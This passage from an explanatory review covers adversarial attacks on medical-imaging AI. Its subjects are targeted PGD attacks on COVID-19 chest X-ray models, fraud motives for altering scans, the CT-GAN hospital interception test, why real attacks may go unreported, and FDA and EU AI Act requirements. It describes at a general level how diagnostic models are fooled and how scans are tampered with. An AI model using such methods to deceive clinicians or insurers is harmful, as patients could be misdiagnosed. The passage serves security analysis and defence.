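where p_j is the model's score for disease j under attack, and r_j is higher the more rarely j occurs together with the original diagnosis. They then aimed PGD at the rare combinations. This lowered the mixed model's 3-accuracy to 11.12%, compared with 32.12% under the non-targeted attack. None of the usual measures tracked this risk. But a rare combination is not necessarily a dangerous one, and a doctor may reject an implausible diagnosis more readily than a believable one. For COVID-19, the share of infected patients whom the model clears would be a simpler and more useful figure.

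The basic concern was still current in 2026. Pal and colleagues introduce their diffusion attack by citing earlier studies by other groups, which consistently found chest X-ray models vulnerable. The degree of vulnerability varied between networks, and some remained after adversarial training.

### Motives and access

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that people inside the healthcare system already have a reason to attack. Some providers choose billing codes that bring in more money than the treatment justifies, and insurers use software to evaluate claims. If that software also analyzed images, a provider could alter a scan to get a claim approved. Li and Liu also considered this kind of fraud.

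A dishonest clinic has easier ways to commit fraud than altering a scan to fool the insurer's software. It can bill for a scan that never took place or submit a sick patient's scan under a healthy patient's name. The swapped scan also holds up better if the insurer sends it to a radiologist, who will see real disease in it but a healthy chest in an adversarial image. The adversarial image's one advantage is that the scan really belongs to the patient, so the clinic can blame the software for the mistake. That may help a clinic that expects an investigation, but it hardly makes an adversarial image the obvious choice.

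Access to the images may be less of an obstacle. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested a hospital's security with its permission, secretly connecting a small device to the internal network and intercepting CT scans. They also built software that adds signs of lung cancer to a scan or removes them, and it deceived most of the radiologists who did not know about the tampering. The altered scans are forgeries, not adversarial examples. An intruder with this much access would often prefer a forgery because it can fool both the doctor and the software. The test covered only one hospital, and encrypting the scans in transit would have made them much harder to intercept.

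### Has anyone done it?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an adversarial attack on a medical-imaging, mask or fever-screening tool in real use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on COVID-19 imaging models, but it concerns the flaws that Roberts and colleagues found and involves no attacker.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A successful attack produces a wrong answer from an image that looks ordinary, and these models gave many wrong answers without being attacked. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary error, a hospital would need the original file from the scanner and a reason to compare it with the image the model received. There is even less evidence to examine when a camera fails to flag a visitor without a mask. Hospitals and manufacturers may also prefer not to disclose an attack.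 If only one attack in 100 became public, there would be a 60% chance of hearing about none of the first 50.

Even if no attacks took place, that would be little evidence of how safe the models were. If hospitals hardly used them, nobody had much to gain by fooling them. The lack of reported attacks is, however, evidence against large, crude ones, which hospital staff would have noticed quickly.

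### What regulators expect

Regulators now treat these attacks as a foreseeable risk. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on medical devices that use AI lists data poisoning and model evasion, its term for inputs designed to cause errors, among the threats manufacturers should consider. Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk in that version because an outside body has to assess it before sale.

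Neither the FDA draft nor the Act sets a minimum accuracy under attack or specifies which attacks to run. A manufacturer could therefore submit a test that uses only FGSM, and the reviewer would decide whether to ask for PGD or an adaptive attack. The medical-device rules would not usually apply to a camera that checks masks or distances, because it does not diagnose anyone.
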